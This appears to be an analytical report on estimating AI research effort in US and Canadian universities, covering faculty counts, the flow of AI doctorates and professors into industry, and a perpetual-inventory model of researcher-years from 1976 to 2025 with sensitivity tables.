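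The series still provides good evidence that demand has moved towards AI. The first study, as summarised on the CCC Blog, covered 223 institutions and named big data, security, and systems and networking as the largest areas for 2015. By 2024 AI was the largest. The change began before the current interest in large language models could have affected hiring, because Wills's AI share was already 18% for 2023, and departments had advertised those posts in autumn 2022. *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, on the recruitment site Academic Jobs, puts AI-related fields at nearly half of the tenure-track computer science posts advertised for 2026. It cites only "recent analyses" for this figure, and its category is probably broader than Wills's, so it does not show that AI's share has more than doubled since 2024.

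### Two estimates for 2025

A professor's rank roughly indicates when they trained, so estimating AI shares by rank is more accurate than applying the latest doctoral share to everyone. The table compares the two methods for the units that answered the 2025 survey. Most assistant professors started within the past decade, so the rank-based method gives them an AI share of 20%, close to the share of recent advertisements. It gives associate professors 14.4%, the share of doctorates from 2012 to 2018, and full professors 13%, roughly the share from 2008 to 2011.

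| Rank | Professors | AI professors at 25% | Share by rank | AI professors by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1,563 | 391 | 20% | 313 |
| Associate | 1,265 | 316 | 14.4% | 182 |
| Full | 1,963 | 491 | 13% | 255 |
| Total | 4,791 | 1,198 | | 750 |

The first estimate is 60% higher than the second, a difference of about 450 people. Associate and full professors account for 370 of them. Applying a flat 25% to these professors amounts to assuming that they chose their subject in 2023, when AI was much more popular than when they were students.

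The second method has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that nobody has changed field. If one in nine of the 4,041 professors it places outside AI had since moved into it, the two estimates would agree. That is quite plausible after a decade in which machine learning spread through vision, language, databases and biology. The lower figure is a better estimate of how many professors trained in AI or were hired for it, and the higher one may be closer to the number who work on it now. A sample of recent publications could show which is more accurate.

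Other definitions would change the result by similar amounts. Including robotics and vision adds about 150 people in the two senior ranks alone. The 20% share for assistant professors may also be too low, because Wills's average includes colleges without doctoral programmes, where security was in greater demand than AI. Scaling from 141 units to all 226 on CRA's list would raise the two totals to about 1,200 and 1,900. These figures are probably too high, as similar estimates for doctorates were.

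### Carrying the count from year to year

Between years with good data, a forecaster can update the number of professors using hires and losses:

stock this year = stock last year + hires − losses.

In 1989–90, for example, departments had 2,550 professors, up 123 from 2,427 the year before. They reported hiring 204 people and losing 161. The formula gives 2,427 + 204 − 161, or 2,470, which is 80 below the reported total.

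Departments new to the survey may explain part of the gap, because they add professors to the total without hiring anyone. The number of computer science departments on the list grew from 123 to 129 in two years, and four departments of average size would have had about 80 professors. Some of the people who left had gone to graduate school, so the losses may also include instructors who were never counted in the total.

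Later surveys have larger mismatches. The 2025 figures cover filled professorships but losses among all full-time faculty except postdocs, because CRA does not break down losses by role. One CRA table lists 295 newly hired professors, while another lists 360 filled posts.

| Survey | Hires | Losses | Change implied | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | 204 | 161 | +43 | +123 |
| 2004–05 | 608 | 162 | +446 | About +87 |
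| 2025 | 295 to 360 | 267 | At least +28 | About −160 in the matched cohort |

The hires for 2004 include postdocs, who usually leave after a few years, but the losses probably omit most departing postdocs, which makes the faculty appear to grow much faster than it did. In 2025, hires would have exceeded losses even if all 267 people who left had been professors, yet the number of professors in the cohort fell by almost 5%. The hires and losses come from a different set of units than the cohort, which could explain some of the discrepancy. CRA's new definitions of faculty roles may also have led some departments to reclassify some professors as teaching faculty. The fall across all three ranks is therefore weaker evidence that research staff shrank than it first appears.

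An error of 80 a year would add up to 800 in a decade, almost a third of the 1989–90 total. It is safer to restart the count from each reliable reported total and use hires and losses only for the years in between.

The same calculation for AI needs two more assumptions. If AI accounted for 21% of the 360 posts filled in 2025, departments hired about 76 AI professors. The 109 units that reported losses lost roughly 5% of their staff, assuming they were of average size. If AI professors left at the same rate, a starting total of 750 would mean 38 departures and net growth of about 5%, while a starting total of 1,200 would mean 60 departures and growth of just over 1%. The growth estimate therefore depends on the uncertain total that the hires and losses were meant to update.

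The loss rate for AI may also differ from 5%. Retirement caused 39% of the losses in 2025, and a field that has hired heavily recently has fewer people close to retiring. Only 7.5% of those who left took jobs outside academia, but that figure covers every specialty, and companies may recruit a larger share of AI professors.

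## The movement of doctorates and professors into industry

A new AI doctorate adds to later academic research only if the graduate stays at a university. The Taulbee Survey has long collected data from departments on their graduates' first jobs. Later moves are harder to follow, and researchers have traced them using online profiles, publications and payroll records.

### First jobs since the 1980s

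In the late 1980s most new computer science doctorates with known jobs stayed in universities. According to *The 1988–89 Taulbee survey report*, 309 of that year's 625 graduates (49%) stayed in academia and 181 (29%) went to industry. Another 56 went overseas, 24 joined government, seven worked for themselves and nine were unemployed. Departments did not know what the other 39 were doing.

These percentages are shares of all 625 graduates. Most later figures leave out people with unknown outcomes, which raises every other share. Without the unemployed and people with unknown outcomes, academia's share in 1988–89 would be 54% and industry's 31%.

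*Historical Trends from Taulbee Surveys* (Vegso 2002) used this narrower base for every class from 1984–85 on. Nonacademic jobs, which include government and self-employment, overtook academic ones with the class of 1990–91, and the nonacademic share peaked with that of 1996–97. The Computing Research Association later extended the figures to 2006–07. The table gives selected years for computer science and computer engineering together. "Academia" means academic jobs in the United States and Canada.

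| Year of degree | Academia | Industry | Outside the US and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | 50% | 34% | 10% |
| 1990–91 | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| 1996–97 | 36% | 54% | 5% |
| 2000–01 | 43% | 49% | 4% |
| 2002–03 | 63% | 29% | 4% |
| 2006–07 | 33% | 54% | 10% |

The biggest swing came after the dot-com crash, when industry's share fell by 20 percentage points in two years. It had fully recovered four years later. Zweben found that 60% of the 2003–04 graduates who took jobs in North America took academic ones. Many of those jobs were temporary. The share of graduates in tenure-track posts fell from 34.2% to 27.5% that year, while the number who became postdocs rose from 89 to 122.

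Industry's share has changed much less in recent years. Among doctorates awarded in the United States whose holders had a known outcome, it was 60.4% in 2020, 63.1% in 2022, 54.8% in 2024 and 61.4% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's matched cohort. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

Industry's share rose by only one point between 2020 and 2025, but the cohort's output of doctorates grew by about half. If departments lost track of the same proportion of graduates in both years, the number who joined companies also grew by about half.

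### Unknown outcomes and temporary posts

In the 2025 figures for all responding units, industry's share of graduates depends on how unknown outcomes are counted. American units awarded 2,093 doctorates and knew the outcome for 1,515 of them. Of those 1,515 graduates, 935 (61.7%) went to industry and 488 (32.2%) to academia. Outcomes were unknown for the other 578, or 28% of all graduates. Industry's share of all 2,093 graduates was 45% if none of those 578 joined a company and 72% if they all did.

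The share of graduates whose destinations were unknown rose from 6% in computer science in 1988–89 to 20% in computing in 2003–04. Departments can easily find a former student on another university's website, so they may lose track of people in companies or abroad more often. If so, industry's true share is somewhat higher than 61.7%, but nobody knows by how much.

Counts of first jobs also understate how many people end up in industry, because the academic total includes postdocs, whose posts are temporary. CRA counted postdocs separately for 2008–2011. Among graduates with known jobs, 18.2% were postdocs, 23.5% had other academic posts and 58.2% worked in industry or government. If half of the postdocs later joined companies, the nonacademic share would rise to about 67%.

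### First jobs of AI graduates

AI was slightly more academic than the rest of computing in those years. Of the 715 graduates with AI as their specialty, 327 went to industry and 141 became postdocs, more than in any other specialty. That is 43 postdocs for every 100 graduates who joined companies, compared with 31 in computing as a whole. The 327 are 46% of all AI graduates, including those whose jobs are unknown, so this percentage is not comparable with the 58.2% above.

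Stanford HAI publishes a yearly series from the same survey, covering 2010 to 2024. The percentages in the last column are shares of the total for the three sectors shown.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 154 | 66% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 123 | 63% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 201 | 67% |
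| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 249 | 72% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

According to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, the series covers only AI graduates whose departments answered the survey and who found work in one of the three sectors. Including people who were self-employed, unemployed or in the "other" category lowers industry's share for 2024 to 62.75%.

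Between 2010 and 2022, the yearly total rose by 208, and industry accounted for 204 of the increase. Over the next two years the total rose by another 80, and academia accounted for 66. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against a "brain drain", the loss of experts from universities to companies. Its summary describes the share going to industry as flat since 2022, but the share fell by 12 points while the number stayed nearly flat, going from 280 to 288.

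It is too early to call this a lasting reversal. In the matched cohort for all computing, industry's share also fell between 2022 and 2024, then recovered most of the loss in 2025. AI may have followed the same path, but the AI series ends in 2024. Some of the 145 people who went into academia that year may be postdocs who will soon join companies.

The number of AI graduates who enter industry can rise because there are more AI graduates or because more of them choose companies. It is the product

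*N* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of graduates with known jobs and *s* is industry's share. From 2010 to 2024, *N* grew 2.9-fold and *s* grew 1.3-fold, so the product grew 3.8-fold, from 76 to 288. If the share had stayed at its 2010 level, about 218 graduates would have joined companies in 2024. Growth in the number of AI graduates therefore explains about 142 of the 212 extra people, and the higher share explains the other 70.

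Industry's share of new AI doctorates rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, but the size of the rise also depends on the starting year. Some of it was a recovery in the job market, because 2004 came soon after the dot-com crash, when only 30% of all computing graduates with known jobs went to industry. By 2010 the AI share was already 49%, so more than half of the rise came before deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, became the leading method in AI.

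### Professors who left for companies

Far fewer professors than new graduates join companies, but professors supervise students and run laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) counts 211 tenured and tenure-track AI professors at North American universities who took company jobs or founded startups between 2004 and 2018.

Gofman and Jin collected the data by hand from LinkedIn. One set of searches looked for profiles with "Professor" and a phrase such as "Machine Learning". Another used the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three large AI conferences. Together the searches produced 14,532 profiles. They removed people who had held only adjunct, clinical or research professorships, which left 4,086. They then looked for professors who had added a company affiliation, and used its starting date as the date of departure.

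One professor left for industry in 2004, and about 40 a year left in 2017 and 2018. Of the 211 professors who left, 149 took jobs and 62 founded startups. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. About two-thirds had tenure, so most were not junior staff who had failed to get a permanent post.

The professors who left were also increasingly influential. Gofman and Jin found that each year's leavers accounted for around 5% of the citations of all sampled AI professors at the same universities between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% by 2018. The comparison includes only universities that lost someone, so it overstates the loss for universities in general. Still, a headcount probably understates how much experienced research talent left.

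The total is probably too low. In checks at four universities, the LinkedIn sample included 71% of the AI professors on average. If it also included 71% of those who left, the true number of departures would be about 297. This estimate may be too high, because people who move to companies have more reason to keep a LinkedIn profile.

The count has also changed between versions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, gives an earlier total of 221 for the same years. In a later version published by the AI Index (2021), Georgia Tech lost 14 professors, the second-largest number, but it was not among the top three in the 2022 paper. The totals differ by only 5%, so the overall trend is more reliable than the figures for single universities. The AI Index version also covers 2019, when departures fell to 33 from 42 in 2018.

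Professors make up a small part of the movement into industry, even after a correction for missing profiles. In Stanford HAI's series, 889 new AI doctorates entered industry between 2010 and 2018 alone. Adjusting an effort series for faculty departures but not for new doctorates' first jobs would miss most of the people who went to companies.

### Effects on the students left behind

Gofman and Jin wanted to know whether these departures affected students who later founded AI companies. They studied 504 founders who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. For each university and graduation year, they estimated

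ln(1 + *E*) = *α* + *θ* + *βD* + *φR* + *ε*.

Here *E* is the number of graduates who went on to found an AI startup, *D* is the average share of AI professors who had left in earlier years, and *R* is the rank of the computer science department. The term *α* removes changes common to all universities in a given year, *θ* removes lasting differences between universities, such as distance from Silicon Valley, and *ε* is what the model does not explain. The main estimate, *β*, shows whether a university produced fewer founders than expected after losing more of its AI professors.

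Departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated reduced the number who founded AI startups. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much departures typically varied, went with a drop of nearly 5%. Those who did found startups raised about 20% less early funding, a difference of $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, nor did those of untenured professors. Gofman and Jin conclude that students who arrived after a professor left missed the chance to learn from that professor, while those already enrolled had learned something before the departure.

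They tested other explanations. A general decline at the university should also have reduced startups in other areas of information technology, but they found no such effect. A weak local economy was unlikely to be the cause, because 87% of the AI founders started their companies in a different city from their university.

These checks don't rule out a problem confined to AI. If an AI group was already losing funding or good students, its professors might have left for that reason, and the group would have produced fewer founders anyway. Gofman and Jin looked at prestigious AI fellowships among new doctoral students and found no sign that departures made it harder to attract talented people, which is some evidence against this explanation. An average university also produced only 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% reduction means about one fewer every thirty years.

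The main limitation for measuring research effort over time is that startups are a poor proxy for research. The study suggests that losing senior professors can weaken later students' training, but it does not show that those students did less or worse research.

### Following researchers through their papers

Publication records cover many more people than a list of professors. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) collected 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020 and used the institutions named on them to reconstruct careers. They kept only researchers they could follow for at least five years and who still appeared in 2015 or later. Of the 60,701 researchers left, 54,113 had worked only outside industry, 1,837 had worked only in industry, and 4,751 had moved from academia to a company.

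For each year, the team assigned each researcher to the institution listed on most of their papers. A summer internship therefore did not count as a career move if the intern published more papers with a university that year. But one year of mainly company papers made someone a "switcher", even if they later returned, so the 4,751 switchers may include people who left only temporarily.

The study used a survival model, which estimates the chance that a researcher still in academia will leave in a given year. With only basic controls, deep learning researchers were about 77% more likely to leave than others. Differences in citations, number of papers and co-authors explained much of this gap, which fell to about 19% after accounting for them. Researchers with more citations and those at an earlier stage of their careers were also more likely to leave.

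They then compared each switcher with a similar academic who stayed, matched on field, gender, years observed, and average numbers of papers and citations. They gave the stayer an imaginary moving date at the same point in their career and compared how the two people's citation rankings changed after that date. This difference-in-differences method subtracts the stayer's change from the switcher's.

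Researchers who moved to industry rose about five percentage points in the citation ranking relative to those who stayed. In a model that allowed the effect to vary over time, the gain started at eight points and shrank by 0.7 points a year, so it would disappear after roughly a decade. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a later paper from the same group using a different database, reports that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved.

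Matching on average citations does not fully account for the possibility that companies hire people whose careers are already taking off. The averages also seem to cover the whole observed career, including years after the move. If so, the matching may remove part of the effect that the team wanted to measure.

A bigger problem for measuring effort is that publication data probably miss many moves into industry, especially to companies that keep their research secret. Someone who leaves a university for a company and never publishes again appears in the data only as an academic whose publications stopped.

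### Following researchers through job records

Employment records solve part of this problem by showing where researchers work even after they stop publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked researchers' papers to confidential job records held by the US Census Bureau and followed 42,000 AI researchers for two decades.

Industry's share of these researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over roughly the same period, its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. A forecaster who divided research effort between universities and companies by counting papers would therefore assign companies a much smaller share than one who counted researchers.

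After a permanent move to industry, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average and received 530% more patents. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. Their pay rose 63% compared with that of similar people who changed jobs within academia. Among the top 1% of AI researchers by earnings, annual pay in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while in academia it rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

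The 68% figure measures where AI researchers work, not how much AI research companies do. Akcigit and colleagues count people as researchers from their first paper onward, and as AI researchers if they have more papers in AI or related fields than in any other field. Someone who published two AI papers as a student and then spent ten years maintaining a bank's software would count as an AI researcher in industry. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, so it can include hospitals and nonprofit laboratories. The team matched 63% of author–paper pairs to job records, but the match rate was stable over time, so the unmatched pairs are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

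The increase is still good evidence that publishing researchers moved towards companies, because the definitions stayed the same. Moves from academia became more frequent around 2017, mostly among young researchers who joined large, established firms. This fits the rise in faculty departures that Gofman and Jin found, but their count ends too soon to show whether the higher rate lasted.

### Joint appointments and returns

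Some professors work for a company without leaving their university. Of the 211 professors in Gofman and Jin's data, 141 left their academic posts completely and 70 kept a university affiliation. Counting all 211 as full losses exaggerates the loss of academic research time. If the 70 had each kept half of their university work, the loss would have equaled 176 full posts.

A faculty roster has the opposite problem because it may list someone on leave as a full professor. For example, Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to run AI work at Google Cloud. If her department's page still listed her, a count based on it would have shown no change, and adding company staff to that count would have included her twice.

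It is unclear whether joint appointments are becoming more or less common. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some professors saw no change in how often universities and companies made these arrangements. Bari, at New York University, thought they had declined because companies were offering millions of dollars for full-time work and focusing more on proprietary research.

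Using job records, Akcigit and colleagues found that, from about 2017, a growing share of AI academics' income came from secondary employment. Their figures probably understate this share, since the records usually omit payments to consultants and contractors. These findings do not contradict Bari, because a professor can earn more from consulting while formal joint posts become rarer. Income is a poor measure of hours worked, especially when a company pays far more per hour than a university.

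There is less evidence about researchers who return to academia. Jurowetzki and colleagues found a substantial flow from industry to education, though more people moved the other way. They suggest that some former academics may have disliked company life and returned, but did not test this. The flow may also include people who started in industry. Gofman and Jin counted 211 departures without subtracting returns, so their figure does not measure the net loss. The recent increase in new doctorates taking academic jobs is not evidence of returns, since those graduates had not left academia.

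### A change in meaning after the mid-2010s

The movement of doctorates and professors into industry changes what a count of academic researchers measures, even when the count's definition stays the same. The change was gradual, but most of the evidence for it dates from around the mid-2010s. The number of new AI doctorates entering industry rose from 77 in 2015 to 134 in 2016, and moves by established academics sped up soon afterwards.

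Companies had already hired more than half of computing graduates with known jobs in 1996–97, so high industry employment was not new. The larger change was in the research done inside companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues counted papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in AI, dividing credit among co-authors. Google had 167 papers and Stanford, the next institution, had 82. By 2025 companies were building nearly all the models that Epoch AI considered notable.

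A faculty series for these years measures how many professors work on AI, but it misses a growing part of the field's research. It can also move in the opposite direction from total research effort. Suppose that 40 professors who spent half their time on research all leave for full-time research jobs in companies. The faculty series falls by the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers, while the field's total rises by 20. If the universities then hire replacements, the series returns to its old level.

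The same problem affects a series that counts only new doctorates who stay in academia. In Stanford HAI's data, their number rose by 10% from 2010 to 2022, from 72 to 79, while the number of all AI graduates with known jobs rose by 135%. A forecaster who used the academic group to represent the whole field would conclude that the supply of new researchers had hardly grown.

A count of all AI doctorates avoids that error because it includes graduates wherever they go. But it leaves out company researchers without doctorates, and it does not show where graduates work or whether they still do research. Employment data help only partly, because CRA's 2025 table puts everyone who joined a company in a single "Industry" row, so a scientist designing new AI models counts the same as someone working in sales.

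Uncertainty about how many industry recruits do research matters more as industry's share of graduates grows. If everyone who enters academia does research, and between 30% and 80% of industry recruits do, the 2010 graduates include between 95 and 133 new researchers. The high estimate is 40% above the low one. For the 2022 graduates, the range is 163 to 303, and the high estimate is 86% above the low one.

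Publishing records do not show which proportion is right, because a company researcher who publishes nothing may be working full time on a secret project. Patents cover some of that work, but many useful results are never patented. Job titles or staff lists from the companies would be better evidence. Without them, a forecaster can use the degree series to count trained entrants and the faculty series to count people in universities, but neither measures total AI research after the mid-2010s.

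## Turning yearly counts into researcher-years

Estimating the number of working researchers from yearly counts of new doctorates requires assumptions about how many graduates enter research, how long they stay and how much of their time they spend on it. Doctoral students need a separate calculation.

### The perpetual inventory

A perpetual inventory applies the same year-to-year update as the faculty count, but with new doctorates as the source of entrants. For AI researchers at universities, the formula is

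*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*) *S*(*t* − 1) + *a* *D*(*t*).

Here *S*(*t*) is the number of academic researchers with doctorates in year *t*, *D*(*t*) is the number of new AI doctorates, *a* is the share of graduates who enter academic research, and *d* is the share of researchers who leave it each year.

When the number of AI doctorates rises quickly, the number of academic researchers rises more slowly. Suppose universities award 100 AI doctorates a year, 30% of the graduates enter academic research and 4% of researchers leave each year. The number of researchers eventually settles at 30 / 0.04, or 750. If the number of doctorates then doubles, the number of researchers eventually doubles too, but it takes 17 years to get halfway there.

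The total effort over a period is

*R* = Σ [*r* *S*(*t*) + *q* *E*(*t*)],

where *r* is the share of working time that researchers with doctorates spend on research, *E*(*t*) is the number of enrolled AI doctoral students, and *q* is the share of their time that goes into research.

### How many graduates enter academic research

For recent graduates, *a* is probably between a quarter and a third. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, 16.2% of the computer science graduates of 2023 had definite plans for a postdoc and 62.3% had a definite job. Of those jobs, 19.8% were in academia, so 12.3% of all graduates had a definite academic job. Among graduates with definite plans for a postdoc or a job, 36% were heading for a postdoc or an academic job. If half of the postdocs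 later leave universities, the share falls to 26%.

The share was higher among 1989 graduates, at 54% by the same calculation. The National Academies' *Human Resources*, a chapter of *Computing the Future*, reports that 43% of that year's computing graduates were taking or seeking permanent academic posts and 11% postdocs, while the plans of another 10% were unknown.

The long-run average lies in between. The Survey of Doctorate Recipients is a federal sample survey, normally run every two years, that follows people with American doctorates through their careers. *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives the 2023 results. It shows that 10,050 of 31,050 employed computer science doctorates, or 32%, worked in educational institutions. That figure covers every generation still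 at work, but it includes people who only teach.

### How long researchers stay

Early results from the same survey show how quickly recent graduates left universities. *Employment Trends Among Scientists and Engineers with Graduate Degrees* (McGeary, 1995) reports where several groups of graduates worked one to four years after the doctorate and again four years later. The groups cover all of science and engineering except psychology. The exit rates below compare the number in university jobs or postdocs at the two dates.

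| Year of doctorate | First count | Four years later | Implied exit rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–72 | 32,822 | 30,740 | 1.6% |
| 1977–80 | 28,875 | 26,186 | 2.4% |
| 1981–84 | 31,094 | 26,119 | 4.3% |

The rising rate partly reflects the spread of postdocs, which were most common in biology, so the rate in computing may have changed differently. Some postdocs also worked outside universities. The survey's response rate fell steadily during the 1980s, to 58% in 1989, and people in academic jobs were more likely to answer. But this bias was similar from one survey to the next, so it should affect these rates less than it affects the totals.

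Professors leave at a similar rate. The departments in the 2025 Taulbee Survey lost roughly 5% of their faculty, but CRA found that 38% of those who left had moved to another university, so about 3% left the university system. EAB, a higher education consultancy, cites turnover of 6.3% among tenure-track faculty in all fields in 2024. If 38% of those departures were also moves to another university, just under 4% of tenure-track faculty left the university system.

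Retirement explains little of this in a young field. The National Academies' *Detailed Statistical Tables* list about 6,600 people with computer science doctorates in 1995. More than half had earned the degree in the previous five years, and the share who had retired rounded to zero. By 2023, 7.3% of people with computing doctorates had retired and were not working, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Retirement status by employment status among doctoral scientists and engineers*.

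Across all fields, 81% of people with doctorates aged 61 to 65 had jobs in 2023, as did 57% of those aged 66 to 70. A constant exit rate of 4% a year removes half of any group within 17 years, long before most of its members retire, so it mainly represents moves to companies and other work. A more precise model would use a higher rate for postdocs and a lower one for tenured professors, and would make retirement depend on age.

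### How much time goes into research

CRA expects tenure-track professors in doctoral departments to spend 40–60% of their time on research. Federal data suggest a lower figure for universities and colleges as a whole. Respondents to the Survey of Doctorate Recipients name the two activities that take up the most hours in a typical week. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions*, 12,400 people with computing doctorates worked at these institutions in 2023. Of these, 4,600 mainly did research and development and 5,600 mainly taught. Another 3,600 named research as their second activity, so about two-thirds had it among their top two.

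The survey ranks activities but doesn't measure hours, so converting the answers into time requires an assumption. If a main activity takes 60% of a person's time and a second activity takes 30%, respondents spend an average of 34% of their time on research. This average counts people who named two kinds of research, such as basic and applied, as spending 90% of their time on it. The group includes administrators and staff at teaching colleges, so 34% is a reasonable lower bound for *r* in an inventory that tries to count only researchers.

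Research time also changes over a career. In the 1995 tables, basic or applied research was the main activity of 46% of employed scientists and engineers within five years of the doctorate, and of 26% after 16 to 25 years. Between these groups, the share who mainly managed or administered rose from 4% to 17%. A professor who becomes a dean stays in the stock but does less research. A forecaster should account for this by lowering *r*. Raising *d* as well would subtract the same lost work twice.

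### Students

In the Computing Research Association's matched cohort, 10,056 students were enrolled in computer science doctorates in 2025 and 1,351 graduated, or 7.4 enrolled students per graduate.

The totals for all respondents give a higher ratio, 16,989 students to 1,909 degrees, or 8.9. This is too high because 128 units reported enrolment and only 95 reported degrees, so the numerator includes students from units whose degrees weren't counted. Dividing the averages per unit gives 6.6, but this also compares different sets of units.

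Even the matched ratio varies from year to year. It was 9.0 in 2020 and about 8.2 in 2024, then fell as a record number of students graduated. Where enrolment figures exist, it is better to use them directly. For earlier decades, which have only degree counts, the simplest substitute is to multiply degrees by a typical ratio.

The ratio is not the same as the time a doctorate takes, because enrolment includes students who never finish. When student numbers are steady,

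*E* / *D* = *T* + *L* (1 − *c*) / *c*,

where *T* is the average time that graduates spend on the degree, *L* is the average time that other students spend before leaving, and *c* is the share who finish. The National Academies give a registered time of 6.0 years for computer science graduates in 1980 and 6.4 in 1989, counting from the bachelor's degree but excluding years away from study. If a third of students drop out after an average of two years, the formula gives 6.4 + 2 × 0.5, or 7.4. If half drop out, it gives 8.4. The exact match with 2025 is partly luck, since student numbers were not steady that year and the dropout rates are only illustrations.

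The cohort's own figures do not give a reliable dropout rate. About 9,580 students were enrolled in 2023–24, 1,164 graduated and about 1,700 started the following autumn. Without dropouts, enrolment in 2024–25 would have been about 10,110, only some 60 above the reported number. That gap implies a dropout rate below 1% a year, which is hard to believe. Departments may not count students who move up from a master's programme as new, in which case this calculation would miss one dropout for each student left out.

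Students also spend part of their time on courses and teaching. About two-fifths of the people who received computing doctorates in 1989 had been funded mainly by research assistantships, and about a fifth by teaching assistantships. Counting each student as half a researcher is a reasonable central assumption, but no survey of hours supports it.

Doctoral students provide most of the academic research time, even if each counts as only half a researcher. The units in the 2025 Taulbee Survey had 19,052 doctoral students, and CRA counted 4,791 professors, 287 researchers and 532 postdocs. If students and professors spend half their time on research and the others all of it, students supply about 9,500 of 12,700 researcher-years, or 75%. If students spend only a quarter of their time on research, they still supply 60%. Students are less experienced, so adjusting for quality would lower their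 share.

### A worked total from 1976 to 2025

The example below covers the United States and Canada. Its doctorate figures are round numbers based on the estimates in earlier sections and on the assumption that AI's share of computing doctorates rose from roughly 10–15% in the early decades to 25% in the 2020s. They are based on a fairly narrow definition of AI and exclude most AI doctorates from other departments.

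The inventory also needs a starting stock. McGeary's tables show that 3,528 people with doctorates worked as computer or information specialists in 1975. If a tenth of them worked on AI and half of those were at universities, the stock was about 175, rounded to 200 in the example.

Few of these people can have had computing doctorates. In McGeary's tables, the number of computer and information specialists drops from 19,797 in 1989 to 5,376 in 1991, while the numbers of physicists and biologists rise sharply, most likely because the later survey sorted people by the field of their doctorate and the earlier ones by their job. If so, almost three-quarters of the 1989 specialists had trained in other subjects, and an inventory built only from computing doctorates misses many early entrants.

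The central case uses *a* = 30%, *d* = 4%, *r* = 50%, seven students per degree and *q* = 50%. The table gives researcher-years to the nearest ten.

| Period | AI doctorates per year | Stock at end of period | Researcher-years, doctorate holders | Researcher-years, students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–80 | 25 | 198 | 500 | 440 | 930 |
| 1981–85 | 35 | 210 | 510 | 610 | 1,130 |
| 1986–90 | 65 | 261 | 600 | 1,140 | 1,740 |
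| 1991–95 | 130 | 393 | 860 | 2,280 | 3,130 |
| 1996–2000 | 130 | 500 | 1,150 | 2,280 | 3,420 |
| 2001–05 | 140 | 602 | 1,410 | 2,450 | 3,860 |
| 2006–10 | 250 | 837 | 1,870 | 4,380 | 6,240 |
| 2011–15 | 350 | 1,167 | 2,600 | 6,130 | 8,730 |
| 2016–20 | 550 | 1,713 | 3,760 | 9,630 | 13,380 |
| 2021–25 | 850 | 2,574 | 5,610 | 14,880 | 20,480 |
| All years | | | 18,860 | 44,190 | 63,050 |

The central total is about 63,000 researcher-years, of which students contributed 70%. The next table shows how the total changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central values. "Low" and "high" refer to the effect on the total, so the low case for the exit rate uses the highest rate.

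| Input | Low | Central | High | Total at low value | Total at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doctorates, relative to the central series | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 44,800 | 93,500 |
| Students' research time | 25% | 50% | 75% | 41,000 | 85,100 |
| Students per degree | 6 | 7 | 9 | 56,700 | 75,700 |
| Share entering academic research | 20% | 30% | 40% | 57,500 | 68,600 |
| Research time of doctorate holders | 35% | 50% | 60% | 57,400 | 66,800 |
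| Yearly exit rate | 6% | 4% | 3% | 60,100 | 64,900 |
| Stock in 1975 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 62,000 | 64,100 |

The total is about 18,500 researcher-years with every input at its low value and about 176,000 with every input at its high value. Both totals are unlikely because the errors would all have to be in the same direction.

The total depends most on how students are treated. Leaving them out cuts the central total to 18,900, a bigger change than any in the table. Among the inputs, the number of AI doctorates has the widest range, closely followed by students' research time. The exit rate has the best evidence but hardly affects the total.

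### Why the early decades matter for growth

More than half of the central total comes from the last ten years, and almost a third from the last five. The first ten years contribute only 3%. Poor data from the 1970s therefore have little effect on the total but a large effect on the growth rate.

In the central case, yearly effort grew 22-fold between 1976–80 and 2021–25, or 7.1% a year, doubling about every ten years. If the starting stock and the number of doctorates in 1976–80 were both twice as high as in the central case, the fifty-year total would rise by only 5%, but growth would slow to 5.5% a year, a doubling every 13 years. If both were half as high, the total would fall by 2% and effort would double about every eight years.

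Counting students also raises the growth rate. Their researcher-years grew 8.2% a year in the central case, compared with 5.5% for people with doctorates, because enrolment directly follows the number of degrees, while the stock of people with doctorates lags behind. A series that included students only in later years, when enrolment data are better, would show much faster growth than either group.

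### Checking the stock

The inventory gives 2,574 academic researchers with doctorates in 2025. The earlier estimates of AI professors, scaled up to all the departments on CRA's list, were about 1,200 and 1,900. If a quarter of postdocs and research staff work on AI, they add about 330, bringing the total to roughly 1,500 to 2,200. The inventory should be somewhat higher because it also includes people at colleges without doctoral programmes, but it may count too many graduates as having lasting research posts.

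Federal data show 12,400 people with computing doctorates at four-year institutions. If 15% to 25% of them work on AI, that is about 1,900 to 3,100 people. This comparison uses an independent headcount but still depends on an assumed AI share.

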